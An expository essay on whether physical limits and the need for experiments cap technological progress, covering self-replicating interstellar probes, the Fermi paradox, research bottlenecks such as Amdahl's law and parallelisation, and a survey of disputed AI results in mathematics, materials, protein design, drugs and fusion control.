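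Dust determines how many probes to send. A probe's chance of surviving falls exponentially with distance, with the probe's width and with the density of dust. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that one in 31 of the fastest probes would reach the farthest galaxies, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. About a quarter of the farthest galaxies would still receive none. If large dust grains were ten times as common, each of those galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes. They name dust and engine efficiency as the weakest parts of their plan.

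The need to brake determines the probe's mass. The table gives the results for three kinds of engine. The launch times assume that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and uses all of that energy to launch probes.

| Braking engine | Speed as a share of light's | Probe mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time to launch all probes | Same with a 500-tonne replicator |
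|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The engines are less plausible than the energy totals. The fission probe must use up all but a millionth of its mass, including its own structure as propellant at the end. But a chain reaction needs at least several hundred grams of uranium-235 even in a very favourable arrangement, so the engine would stop long before the probe reached its final mass of 30 grams. If the final mass had to be 100 kilograms, launching all the fission probes would take ten weeks instead of half an hour.

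The fusion probe has a similar weakness. In the reaction Armstrong and Sandberg use, neutrons carry away four-fifths of the energy, and no magnetic nozzle can steer them backwards. If only the charged particles pushed the probe, it would have to weigh over a billion tonnes instead of 15 tonnes. Fusing deuterium with helium-3 produces mostly charged particles, but this reaction is harder to start.

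After landing on an asteroid or planet, the replicator would copy itself, then build a new swarm and launcher and send probes to the other stars in its galaxy. This assumes it still works after a journey of up to billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that an inert machine could last that long, but no one has tested any machine for even a thousand years.

The scheme is too optimistic in several places, but a less ambitious version would need much less. One 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as the world uses in a year. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, 10,000 square kilometres of solar collectors could supply that in a year, even after the launcher's losses. Sending a few probes to nearby stars at a tenth of light speed would be easier still. If someone can build a self-replicating probe, a lack of energy will not prevent it from spreading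 through the galaxy.

### Machines and living passengers

Almost everything that makes these probes feasible depends on carrying no people. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the smallest self-sufficient crew would need a ship of thousands of tonnes, about 100 million times the mass of their replicator. The gun's acceleration would also kill the crew instantly. People could tolerate an acceleration of one Earth gravity, which would bring them to half the speed of light in about six months, but the engine or beam would have to run the whole time.

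A crew travelling to Proxima at a tenth of light speed would have to keep a sealed ecosystem going for four decades with no outside help, twenty times as long as Biosphere 2's troubled experiment. Longer lifespans would make the trip easier to bear but would not reduce the ship's mass.

Minds running on computers could be much lighter to transport than human bodies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a diamond storing each bit as one of two kinds of carbon atom could hold 5 × 10²² bits per gram. If 100 terabytes were enough to describe a brain, one gram could hold the data for about 60 million people. Sending people this way depends on whether uploading works and whether it preserves the person.

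### Does the silent sky point to a low ceiling?

If probes could spread this easily, alien ones might have reached the Earth long ago. Intelligent life seems likely to arise elsewhere, yet astronomers have found no sign of it, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that even slow ships could colonise our galaxy, which is about 10 billion years old, in 50 million to a billion years. They add that if civilisations had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, those from more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now.

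The astrophysicist Robin Corbet's explanation for why we see no other civilisations resembles Willems's plateau. He proposes that technology levels off, particularly in energy use, with no further leap as large as electricity and no help from unknown physics. He also supposes that our galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations near that level, which never build Dyson swarms or beacons powerful enough for us to see.

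He supports the first premise with signs of slowing progress, such as studies that find newer papers and patents less disruptive, and with the fall in American energy use per person since 1979. These are weak evidence of a limit. Energy use per person can fall because machines become more efficient or factories move abroad, even if people could use more. He bases the second premise on the principle that humanity is probably typical, since being the only civilisation would make us too special.

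Corbet also has to explain the absence of probes, because he accepts that near-future technology might reach the closest stars. In his illustrative model, the galaxy has 100,000 civilisations, and one of them explores with robotic probes that advance at a thousandth of the speed of light. It loses interest after meeting 100 others, because it learns less from each new encounter and the probes might become dangerous. By then it has explored for almost two million years and covered about 0.1% of the galaxy.

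But if all 100,000 did this, they would cover the galaxy 100 times over. Early contacts might persuade many to stay at home, yet even 1,000 explorers could cover it once. Probes would therefore probably have passed through our part of the galaxy, and Corbet's explanation requires that they left no trace we have noticed. Their low speed does little to explain why we haven't seen them, because even at a thousandth of light speed, probes could cross the galaxy in a little over 100 million years, about 1% of its age. In his account, boredom and fear stop the probes, rather than a technological limit. He admits that this may be the weakest part of his argument, because it requires every civilisation to behave that way.

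A lower limit on technology could better explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations, if it meant that no machine could copy itself in space or survive the trip between stars. Armstrong and Sandberg object that such a limit would have to hold for any technology that any species could invent. Corbet has a good answer, which is that the laws of nature apply to every species, whereas motives may differ. But nobody has identified a law that forbids such machines, and bacteria show that matter can copy itself.

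*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) discusses three rival explanations for why we have not detected aliens: intelligent life may be rare or short-lived, rapid expansion may be too difficult, or aliens may be hiding from us. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) develops the second, suggesting that civilisations cannot keep growing exponentially. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that several civilisations could exist and never notice each other if each lasted about 5,000 to 100,000 years. Searches have also covered only a small part of the sky and of the possible signals.

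Because the silence has so many other possible explanations, it can shift the odds of a low ceiling only a little. Suppose someone starts by giving a low ceiling a 20% chance, and thinks silence would be 90% likely with a low ceiling and 60% likely without one, mainly because life may be rare. The silence should raise their estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. Someone who thinks intelligent life is common would raise it more. Working out whether a particular machine would break a physical law is a more direct test.

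Even Corbet's plateau may be well above our own level. He writes that other civilisations may be "much more technologically advanced than contemporary Earth", provided they don't harness whole stars or fill the galaxy with probes. Fusion power, cities on Mars and much longer lives would all fit within that limit.

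## Can better reasoning replace experiments?

Molecular machines, much longer lives and probes to nearby stars break no known law of physics, so the ceiling argument doesn't rule them out. The search argument is that inventors learn what works mainly by trying it, and that even a very fast mind has to wait for the result. If this is right, these technologies could still be decades away.

### Trial, error and waiting

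Splitting Infinity's blog post *Breakthroughs rare and decreasing* describes innovation as trying things in the real world and keeping what works. Engineers ran steam engines before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and researchers found many drugs by accident. It argues that theory makes physical trials more efficient but doesn't replace them, so even AIs as capable as Nobel laureates would spend most of their time waiting for results. The post makes an exception for mathematics.

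Theory came first in other cases. Einstein described the process behind the laser in 1917, 43 years before anyone built one. But his theory did not specify which material to use. An earlier measurement had made ruby look hopeless, but Theodore Maiman took his own measurements, got a different result, and used ruby to build the first laser.

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how a cell ages just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Kelly expects fast simulations of cells, but people would have to check them against real cells, which can't be hurried. He agrees that a superhuman AI would speed up discovery and objects only to the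 idea of instant results.

In the scenario he criticises, an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins by email and has a working nanodevice two days later. Part of this has since happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. But it was trained on some 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades.

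*Contra EY*, a forum post, predicts that AGI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of human workers. The prediction is based on how long earlier technologies took to develop. LEDs took about 30 years to go from the laboratory to commercial lighting, and mRNA vaccines took 36 years from the first synthetic mRNA to mass production. Commenters reply that these periods include years when few people were working on the problem or the right materials did not exist.

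### The rising cost of ideas

Progress also takes more researchers than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across several industries, products and firms. Chip makers kept doubling transistor density at a steady pace, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

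In Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentator asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark for research productivity. Doubling the density of Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, meant adding about 200 transistors per square millimetre, while doubling the H100's density means adding about 100 million. Measured in transistors added, researchers have become far more productive.

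A large enough workforce could also outrun the decline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an equation based on the work of Bloom and colleagues:

growth rate of technology = constant × (number of researchers)^0.75 × (level of technology)^−2.4.

Doubling the number of researchers makes technology grow about 1.7 times as fast (an exponent of 0.75), while doubling the level of technology makes it grow about a fifth as fast. If the effective number of researchers grew fivefold each year for a decade, it would rise almost ten-millionfold. Technology, measured by the productivity of the whole economy, would end the decade about 50 times higher, an increase that would otherwise take more than 300 years. The exponent is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has observed research with ten million times today's workforce.

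### What computers cannot work out

People still have to wait for some experiments because computers can't predict every result. Exact calculations are out of reach for many interacting electrons, such as those in superconductors. Even 50 electron spins can take about 18 million gigabytes to describe, and each extra spin can double that. Forethought estimates that chips could become three million times better before reaching Landauer's limit, but even then they could handle only about 21 more spins. Quantum computers might do much better on some of these problems, though probably not all.

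Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common, density functional theory, replaces the joint description of all the electrons with their density at each point in space. Computing time then grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of a molecule makes the calculation take about eight times as long. The theory would be exact if anyone knew the right formula for one part of the energy. The formulas chemists use are often wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more. Because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes a predicted rate almost fiftyfold at room temperature.

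More accurate methods exist, but with one of the best, doubling the size of the molecule makes the calculation take about 128 times as long. The choice of method can reverse a conclusion, as it did for the simulated germanium tool for building diamond.

Simulating the motion of atoms takes many small steps. A typical program calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms forward by two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and repeats. Simulating the 20 minutes in which *E. coli* copies itself would take 6 × 10¹⁷ steps. The fastest special-purpose computers need about a microsecond per step, so the run would last 19,000 years, even if such a computer could hold a whole cell. Adding processors would not help much, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Biologists can use coarser models that skip most of the steps, but then they need measurements to check what the models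 leave out.

*Contra EY* gives the computation needed for simulation as a reason why AGI could not avoid trial and error. One commenter replies that an AI wouldn't have to predict how every protein behaves, because it could build its machine from the ones that are easier to predict, even if the design ended up with more parts. This is a good reply for machines, since one predictable design is enough. It helps less in medicine, because treatments have to work in the human body even where it is hard to simulate.

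Chaos also limits prediction, because small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Amodei thinks that even an extremely powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, for example three bodies orbiting under their own gravity, only slightly further ahead than we can now. In the solar system, errors in the Earth's calculated position grow about tenfold every 10 million years, so an error of 15 metres today would reach 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years. Measuring the position 10,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 40 million years.

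Chaos is less of a problem for engineers, because they can measure again and correct. Pilots, for example, fly through turbulence that nobody can predict in detail.

### Testing less and learning more

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add if everything else stayed the same. Amodei wants to ask the same about intelligence, and calls the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He thinks more intelligence would likewise add little to particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Over a longer period, a more intelligent researcher could ease such limits by designing a better accelerator or finding a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

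Amodei expects better reasoning to bring high returns in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise what they could do with it. Better reasoning would probably have saved only part of that time, because they spent much of it doing experiments to find out how the system worked.

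Some of Amodei's critics think he underrates intelligence. They argue that the laws of physics would fit on a postcard, so once those laws are known, further experiments are, in principle, only a way to save computation. Others reply that the laws describe how things change but not what exists, so someone who knew only the laws could say nothing useful about, for example, dogs. A superintelligence could also read everything people have published. The number of new experiments it needed would depend on how much it could learn from those records that people haven't already, which nobody has measured.

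Better reasoning can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works and nobody knows which. Testing them in random order would take about 500 tests on average. If an AI's predictions placed the right compound somewhere in the top 50, finding it would take about 25. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models how scientists can use AI predictions, instead of theory or intuition, to decide which possibilities to try first.

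If the compounds can be mixed without affecting each other, ten tests are enough. The researcher numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and uses one test for each digit. Each test mixes all the compounds that have a 1 in that position, so reading each positive result as a 1 and each negative as a 0 gives the number of the right compound. All ten tests can run at once. Even a superintelligence could not guarantee success with nine yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible patterns of results. To do so, it would need prior knowledge about the compounds or an instrument that measured more than yes or no.

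Sometimes researchers know enough to skip the final test. In 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the complete design, because physicists could calculate from laboratory measurements that it would work. They were less sure of the more complicated plutonium bomb, so they tested it in the desert first.

More effective drugs also need smaller trials. Amodei says clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. By the usual statistical standards, showing that a drug raises survival from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug raised survival to 90%, about 20 in each group would be enough. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible.

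Instruments can also improve a great deal. An international project took 13 years to sequence the first human genome, and a modern machine can sequence one in about a day.

### How much would faster thinking help?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows how far one slow step can hold back the rest. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster,

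overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S).

Suppose an engineer spends nine months designing a prototype and three months testing it. If AI makes the design work 100 times faster, it takes less than three days, but the tests still take three months. The cycle shrinks from 12 months to about 3.1, which makes it about 3.9 times faster. Even if the design work took no time, the cycle would be only 4 times faster.

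The shares vary between fields. The times in the table are illustrative, except the 20 weeks for making a chip, which is within the 14 to 24 weeks that a commenter on *Contra EY* gives.

| Project | Design | Building and testing | Speed-up with design 100 times faster | Speed-up if tests also take a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28 days | 2 days | 13 | 38 |
| Computer chip | 78 weeks | 20 weeks | 4.7 | 17 |
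| New material | 3 months | 9 months | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Ageing drug, tested in people | 2 years | 20 years | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Once design is fast, almost all further gains have to come from faster tests or fewer of them. A project that needs ten of the engineer's 12-month cycles takes ten years. Fast design shortens that to about 31 months, or about nine months if better designs also succeed after three cycles instead of ten.

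Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses AI improving its own software, which could be especially fast because nobody has to manufacture anything. But testing a new way to train AI can require training a large model for months. Unless results from small models reliably predict results for large ones, this research looks more like the chip in the table than like ordinary software.

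The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a more general model in which the least productive tasks hold back the rest. Estimates he cites from hundreds of scientific and technological fields suggest that bottlenecks in a typical field are about as strong as in Amdahl's law. If machines became infinitely good at everything they did, progress per dollar would rise at most fourfold if AI took over a quarter of the tasks that human researchers now do, and at most 225-fold if it took over nine-tenths. A tenfold increase would require AI to take over about half.

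Amdahl's law would give only a 15-fold speed-up where Jones's model gives 225, because laboratories in his model put the money they save into the remaining tasks. That money could buy more microscopes, but it couldn't make a mouse age faster. Economics, Jones's own field, shows how little speeding up one step can achieve. A computer can do calculations in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not progressed at anything like that pace.

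### Can a million researchers work at once?

Laboratories can also save time by running many projects at once. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes an early experiment with teams of AI agents that write research papers and share them. Three teams working in parallel reached the same levels of accuracy sooner than one team did, but they cost about $280, compared with $92 for the single team, partly because they duplicated some work.

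In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues that such losses could become much more important. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second team that writes the same paper adds nothing. Standard growth models allow for some of this waste, but in them each doubling of the number of researchers still speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

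In Trammell's model, effective research is either the total research effort available or the amount that existing tools can divide into useful tasks, coordinate and put back together, whichever is smaller. The second amount depends on what he calls "parallelization technology". In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many ideas at once, so the factory could make use of more engineers.

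Suppose a field can use at most 100 times its present research effort, and better tools double that maximum every year. If AI makes research effort grow tenfold a year, effort reaches the maximum in just under three years. After that, useful research effort only doubles each year, however many AI researchers there are.

In Trammell's model, what happens after AI automates AI research depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the result is the same as in the standard models. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

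He still thinks automation will probably cause an explosion in technology. AI researchers can share code and experimental records without years of training, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. Their intelligence can increase as well as their number. But copies of one model have similar biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Training runs also include steps that must happen in sequence, and adding more chips doesn't speed these up, although faster chips would.

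Nobody knows at what point adding more AI agents stops helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model more efficient to train, and the same amount of time to work on it. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

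### Estimating one technology at a time

We can't tell how soon a particular machine will arrive from an estimate for research in general. Epoch AI proposes that researchers define one technology precisely, state their assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long the AI would need or what resources it would use. The assumptions could include the number of AI workers, their speed and the robots they control.

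Epoch argues that little existing work examines which technologies AI could make possible. Economists usually measure the effects of AI by GDP, but we could not infer from a hundredfold rise in GDP whether anyone could upload a brain. Other writers cite the fact that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which is weak evidence about machines. Exploratory engineers have studied particular technologies, but almost never with explicit assumptions about AI. The only public example Epoch could think of was Binder's work on solar power after AGI.

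Epoch argues that finding a plausible way to build something is easier than predicting when it will be built, in response to people who think the future is too uncertain. For those who object that nobody can model a superintelligence, Epoch suggests starting with a billion AIs that match top human experts. If these AIs could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Smarter AIs might also succeed where these would fail, but the estimate would still show which abilities matter most.

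The procedure could be applied to Drexler's minimal assembler. Suppose the goal is a tool that places atoms with no more than one error in 10⁸ operations, and a million expert-level AIs control 1,000 microscopes that each perform one operation a minute. Carrying out 10⁸ operations would take about ten weeks. Faster thinking would not shorten the test, but ten times as many microscopes would cut it to about a week. A poor design that made one error in 1,000 operations would usually produce an error within a few minutes. The AIs would therefore help most by inventing better tools to test and by building more and faster microscopes.

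## What have AI systems found so far in science and engineering?

AI systems have proposed new proofs, crystals, proteins and drugs, and people have tested some of them. Outside mathematics, the results that have held up best mostly let people do something they could already do, but sooner or with less work. The table is ordered roughly from results that exist only on paper to results in everyday use.

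| Result | Furthest published test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts | Computer-checked proofs for about 42% of the main results |
| GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals | Simulation for most, though laboratories had made 736 |
| Anthropic's enzyme system in viruses | Laboratory tests of one part, with its function unknown |
| AI-designed proteins and enzymes | Laboratory tests |
| Controllers for fusion plasma | Experimental reactors |
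| Rentosertib, a lung drug | A trial with 71 patients |
| Baricitinib for COVID | In use in hospitals |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | In use in Google's data centres |

### Mathematics

Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, about 11 for each family. Most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro.

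Many of the proofs still need checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious.

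Even a Lean proof certifies only the statement written in Lean. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. A Cambridge-led team then found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

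Originality is harder to check than correctness. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had claimed that GPT-5 solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it had only found solutions that other people had already published (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

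If the 2026 results hold up, AI has solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, which it has rarely done in the physical sciences. But a proof alone doesn't change what people can build. Genewein and colleagues describe the Navier–Stokes result as a "finite-time blowup", in which the solution stops being well behaved after a finite time. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, while real water consists of molecules, so the proof doesn't show that water can behave this way.

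### The dispute over new materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a neural network called GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 381,000 of which should be stable. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds of the same elements has a lower energy. GNoME estimated the energies quickly, and researchers checked the promising cases with slower quantum calculations, then used the results to train GNoME further. Laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the structures, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are sound.

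But few of the predictions looked useful. In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. More than 18,000 of the predicted compounds contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium and actinium.

The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted materials. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in a furnace and X-rayed the product. Software then compared the X-ray pattern with the expected one and, when a recipe failed, suggested another. In the same month as GNoME's announcement, the team reported 41 new materials from 58 attempts in 17 days.

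A group including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Each element has its own positions in the predicted crystals, but two similar metals often share positions at random in real ones, and the X-ray patterns of the two arrangements can be hard to tell apart.

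The predictions missed this because the calculations apply at absolute zero, where a random arrangement has no advantage. If either of two metals can occupy a position with equal probability, that position has an entropy of k ln 2, the same as an unknown bit in a computer's memory. At 1,200 kelvin, this entropy lowers the free energy by kT ln 2, or about 0.07 electronvolts per position, which can easily outweigh the energy saved by an orderly arrangement.

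Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did run for 17 days with little help, but the lab was weak at identifying what they had made.

A similar problem arose with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes crystals with requested properties. In January 2025 Microsoft reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had made one of the proposed crystals, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. The researchers had asked for a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals and measured 169. A chemist then pointed out that researchers had already described a disordered form of the compound in 1972, and that this form was in MatterGen's training data.

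Another Microsoft project, with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, produced a working battery. The project narrowed 32 million candidate electrolytes down to 18 in about 80 hours. The laboratory built prototypes with one that could need up to 70% less lithium, because sodium replaces part of it. The electrolyte belonged to a known family, so chemists could probably have found it without AI. No commercial product appears to use a material first proposed by GNoME, the A-Lab or MatterGen.

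One widely cited study of AI's effect on materials scientists is worthless as evidence. In late 2024, a doctoral student at MIT reported that among 1,018 scientists at a large company's laboratory, those using an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Prominent economists praised the paper, and people repeated its figures for months before anyone confirmed where the data came from. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Whether AI helps in such laboratories remains an open question.

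### Designed proteins and enzymes

DeepMind has used its AI system AlphaFold to predict the shapes of over 200 million proteins, about 1,200 times the number of measured structures used to train it. Biologists could already determine these shapes by experiment, but a single one could take months or years.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a test in which Claude, the company's AI model, designed new proteins to bind to 15 targets. Over 20% of the designs worked in the laboratory, though the success rate for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. In 2023, human experts using RFdiffusion, a specialised AI tool, had reached 19% on five other targets, so Claude's main contribution was to do much of the experts' work.

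The specialised tools brought the larger improvement, because typically fewer than 1% of designs had worked before them. If each design has a 1% chance of working, a laboratory must test about 300 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. If each has a 20% chance, the laboratory needs to test only 14.

Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only hold a molecule, because they must also speed up a reaction. In 2025 David Baker's team reported AI-designed enzymes that split a test molecule with an efficiency of about 2 × 10⁵ reactions per second for each mole of the molecule in a litre. An enzyme can't react with molecules faster than they drift into it, which limits its efficiency to roughly 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the same units. The best design is at least 500 times below that limit. It is about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme, but a few natural enzymes come close to the limit.

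Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports a new TnpB, a tiny enzyme that uses RNA to find its target. Doudna's team designed it with AI and showed that it binds and cuts DNA, as natural TnpBs do. Small enzymes are valuable in gene therapy because the viruses that carry them into cells have little room.

### The enzyme system found in viruses

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result from the company's biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They collected over 200,000 genes for possible reverse transcriptases, then narrowed them to about 3,500 candidate systems and finally to about 20, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función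 desconocida en ciertos virus*. An agent found that in viruses that infect bacteria, one of the genes sits beside short DNA sequences repeated at regular intervals, a layout similar to CRISPR's.

The company says this analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, while the search took up to 20,000 agent-hours. The agents were faster mainly because hundreds of them worked at once.

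The laboratory evidence is still thin. Data from another group's 2022 experiment showed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules during infection, and Anthropic's scientists found that they also do so when put into *E. coli*. The scientists have not shown that the supposed enzyme copies anything, and nobody knows what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people did all the experiments and that outside scientists had not yet reviewed the paper.

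Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had already studied these enzymes for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his claim that he found them in 2022 and that his group used the same 2022 data to identify the RNA molecules over a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group had not published its findings. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says the enzymes belong to a known class called retrons and are nothing like CRISPR.

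Mestre had given Claude drafts of his thesis. He suspects that Anthropic trained Claude on them, but thinks it more likely that its scientists already knew about the enzymes and guided the search more than they admitted. He concedes he has no proof that Claude drew on his work. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists cannot see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, and credits Claude with recognising the repeats and an additional protein (The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*).

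The dispute matters mainly for judging how independently Claude worked. If Mestre's account is accurate, the discovery was within human reach. Both groups still have to find out what the system does, which is slower work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge.

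### Drugs in human trials

Doctors already use at least one treatment that AI helped to find. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used AI to search a database of medical knowledge for existing drugs that might treat COVID, and picked baricitinib, an arthritis drug. In a British trial with over 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of patients given baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. American regulators approved it for COVID in 2022. Doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system, so someone would probably have tested baricitinib eventually, but finding it even a few months earlier was valuable during a pandemic.

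Rentosertib is a newer kind of drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to block and to design the molecule. It is meant to treat a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 less. Each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the protein to a drug candidate. Testing the drug in people has already taken longer.

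A 2024 review counted how many AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in clinical trials. In the first phase, which mostly tests safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, better than the usual rate. In the second, which tests for a benefit, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the average rate. With only ten drugs, the true second-phase success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The results suggest that AI produces molecules that are safer or otherwise better suited to use as drugs, but they don't yet show that it is better at choosing which biological process to target.

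### Plasma control and AlphaEvolve

A tokamak, the most common type of experimental fusion reactor, uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas of charged particles at millions of degrees. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a neural network had adjusted the 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Lausanne 10,000 times a second. The network learned to do this in a simulator and then worked on the real machine. Ordinary controllers could already produce most of the plasma shapes it made, though designing a controller for each shape takes engineers a lot of work. The network also briefly held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once.

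Two years later a Princeton-led team used AI on a tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it. Better control could make fusion power stations more practical, but neither experiment produced more energy than it used.

Google already uses results from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs. A language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. In May 2025 Google said that one resulting rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres had recovered an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity for over a year. That is a lot of computing at Google's scale, though it is worth about six days of ordinary progress if computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year.

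DeepMind's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. According to DeepMind's paper, standard design software also caught the saving at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier. AlphaEvolve did better in mathematics, where it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method takes when applied twice.

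### What this implies for more capable AI

The physical results are a poor guide to what far more capable AI could do, partly because they are old. Insilico's search for a lung drug began in 2019, and the plasma controller dates from 2022. Drugs designed with the best models of 2026 would not normally finish their trials until the 2030s, so a lack of approved drugs today is weak evidence about what those models can do.

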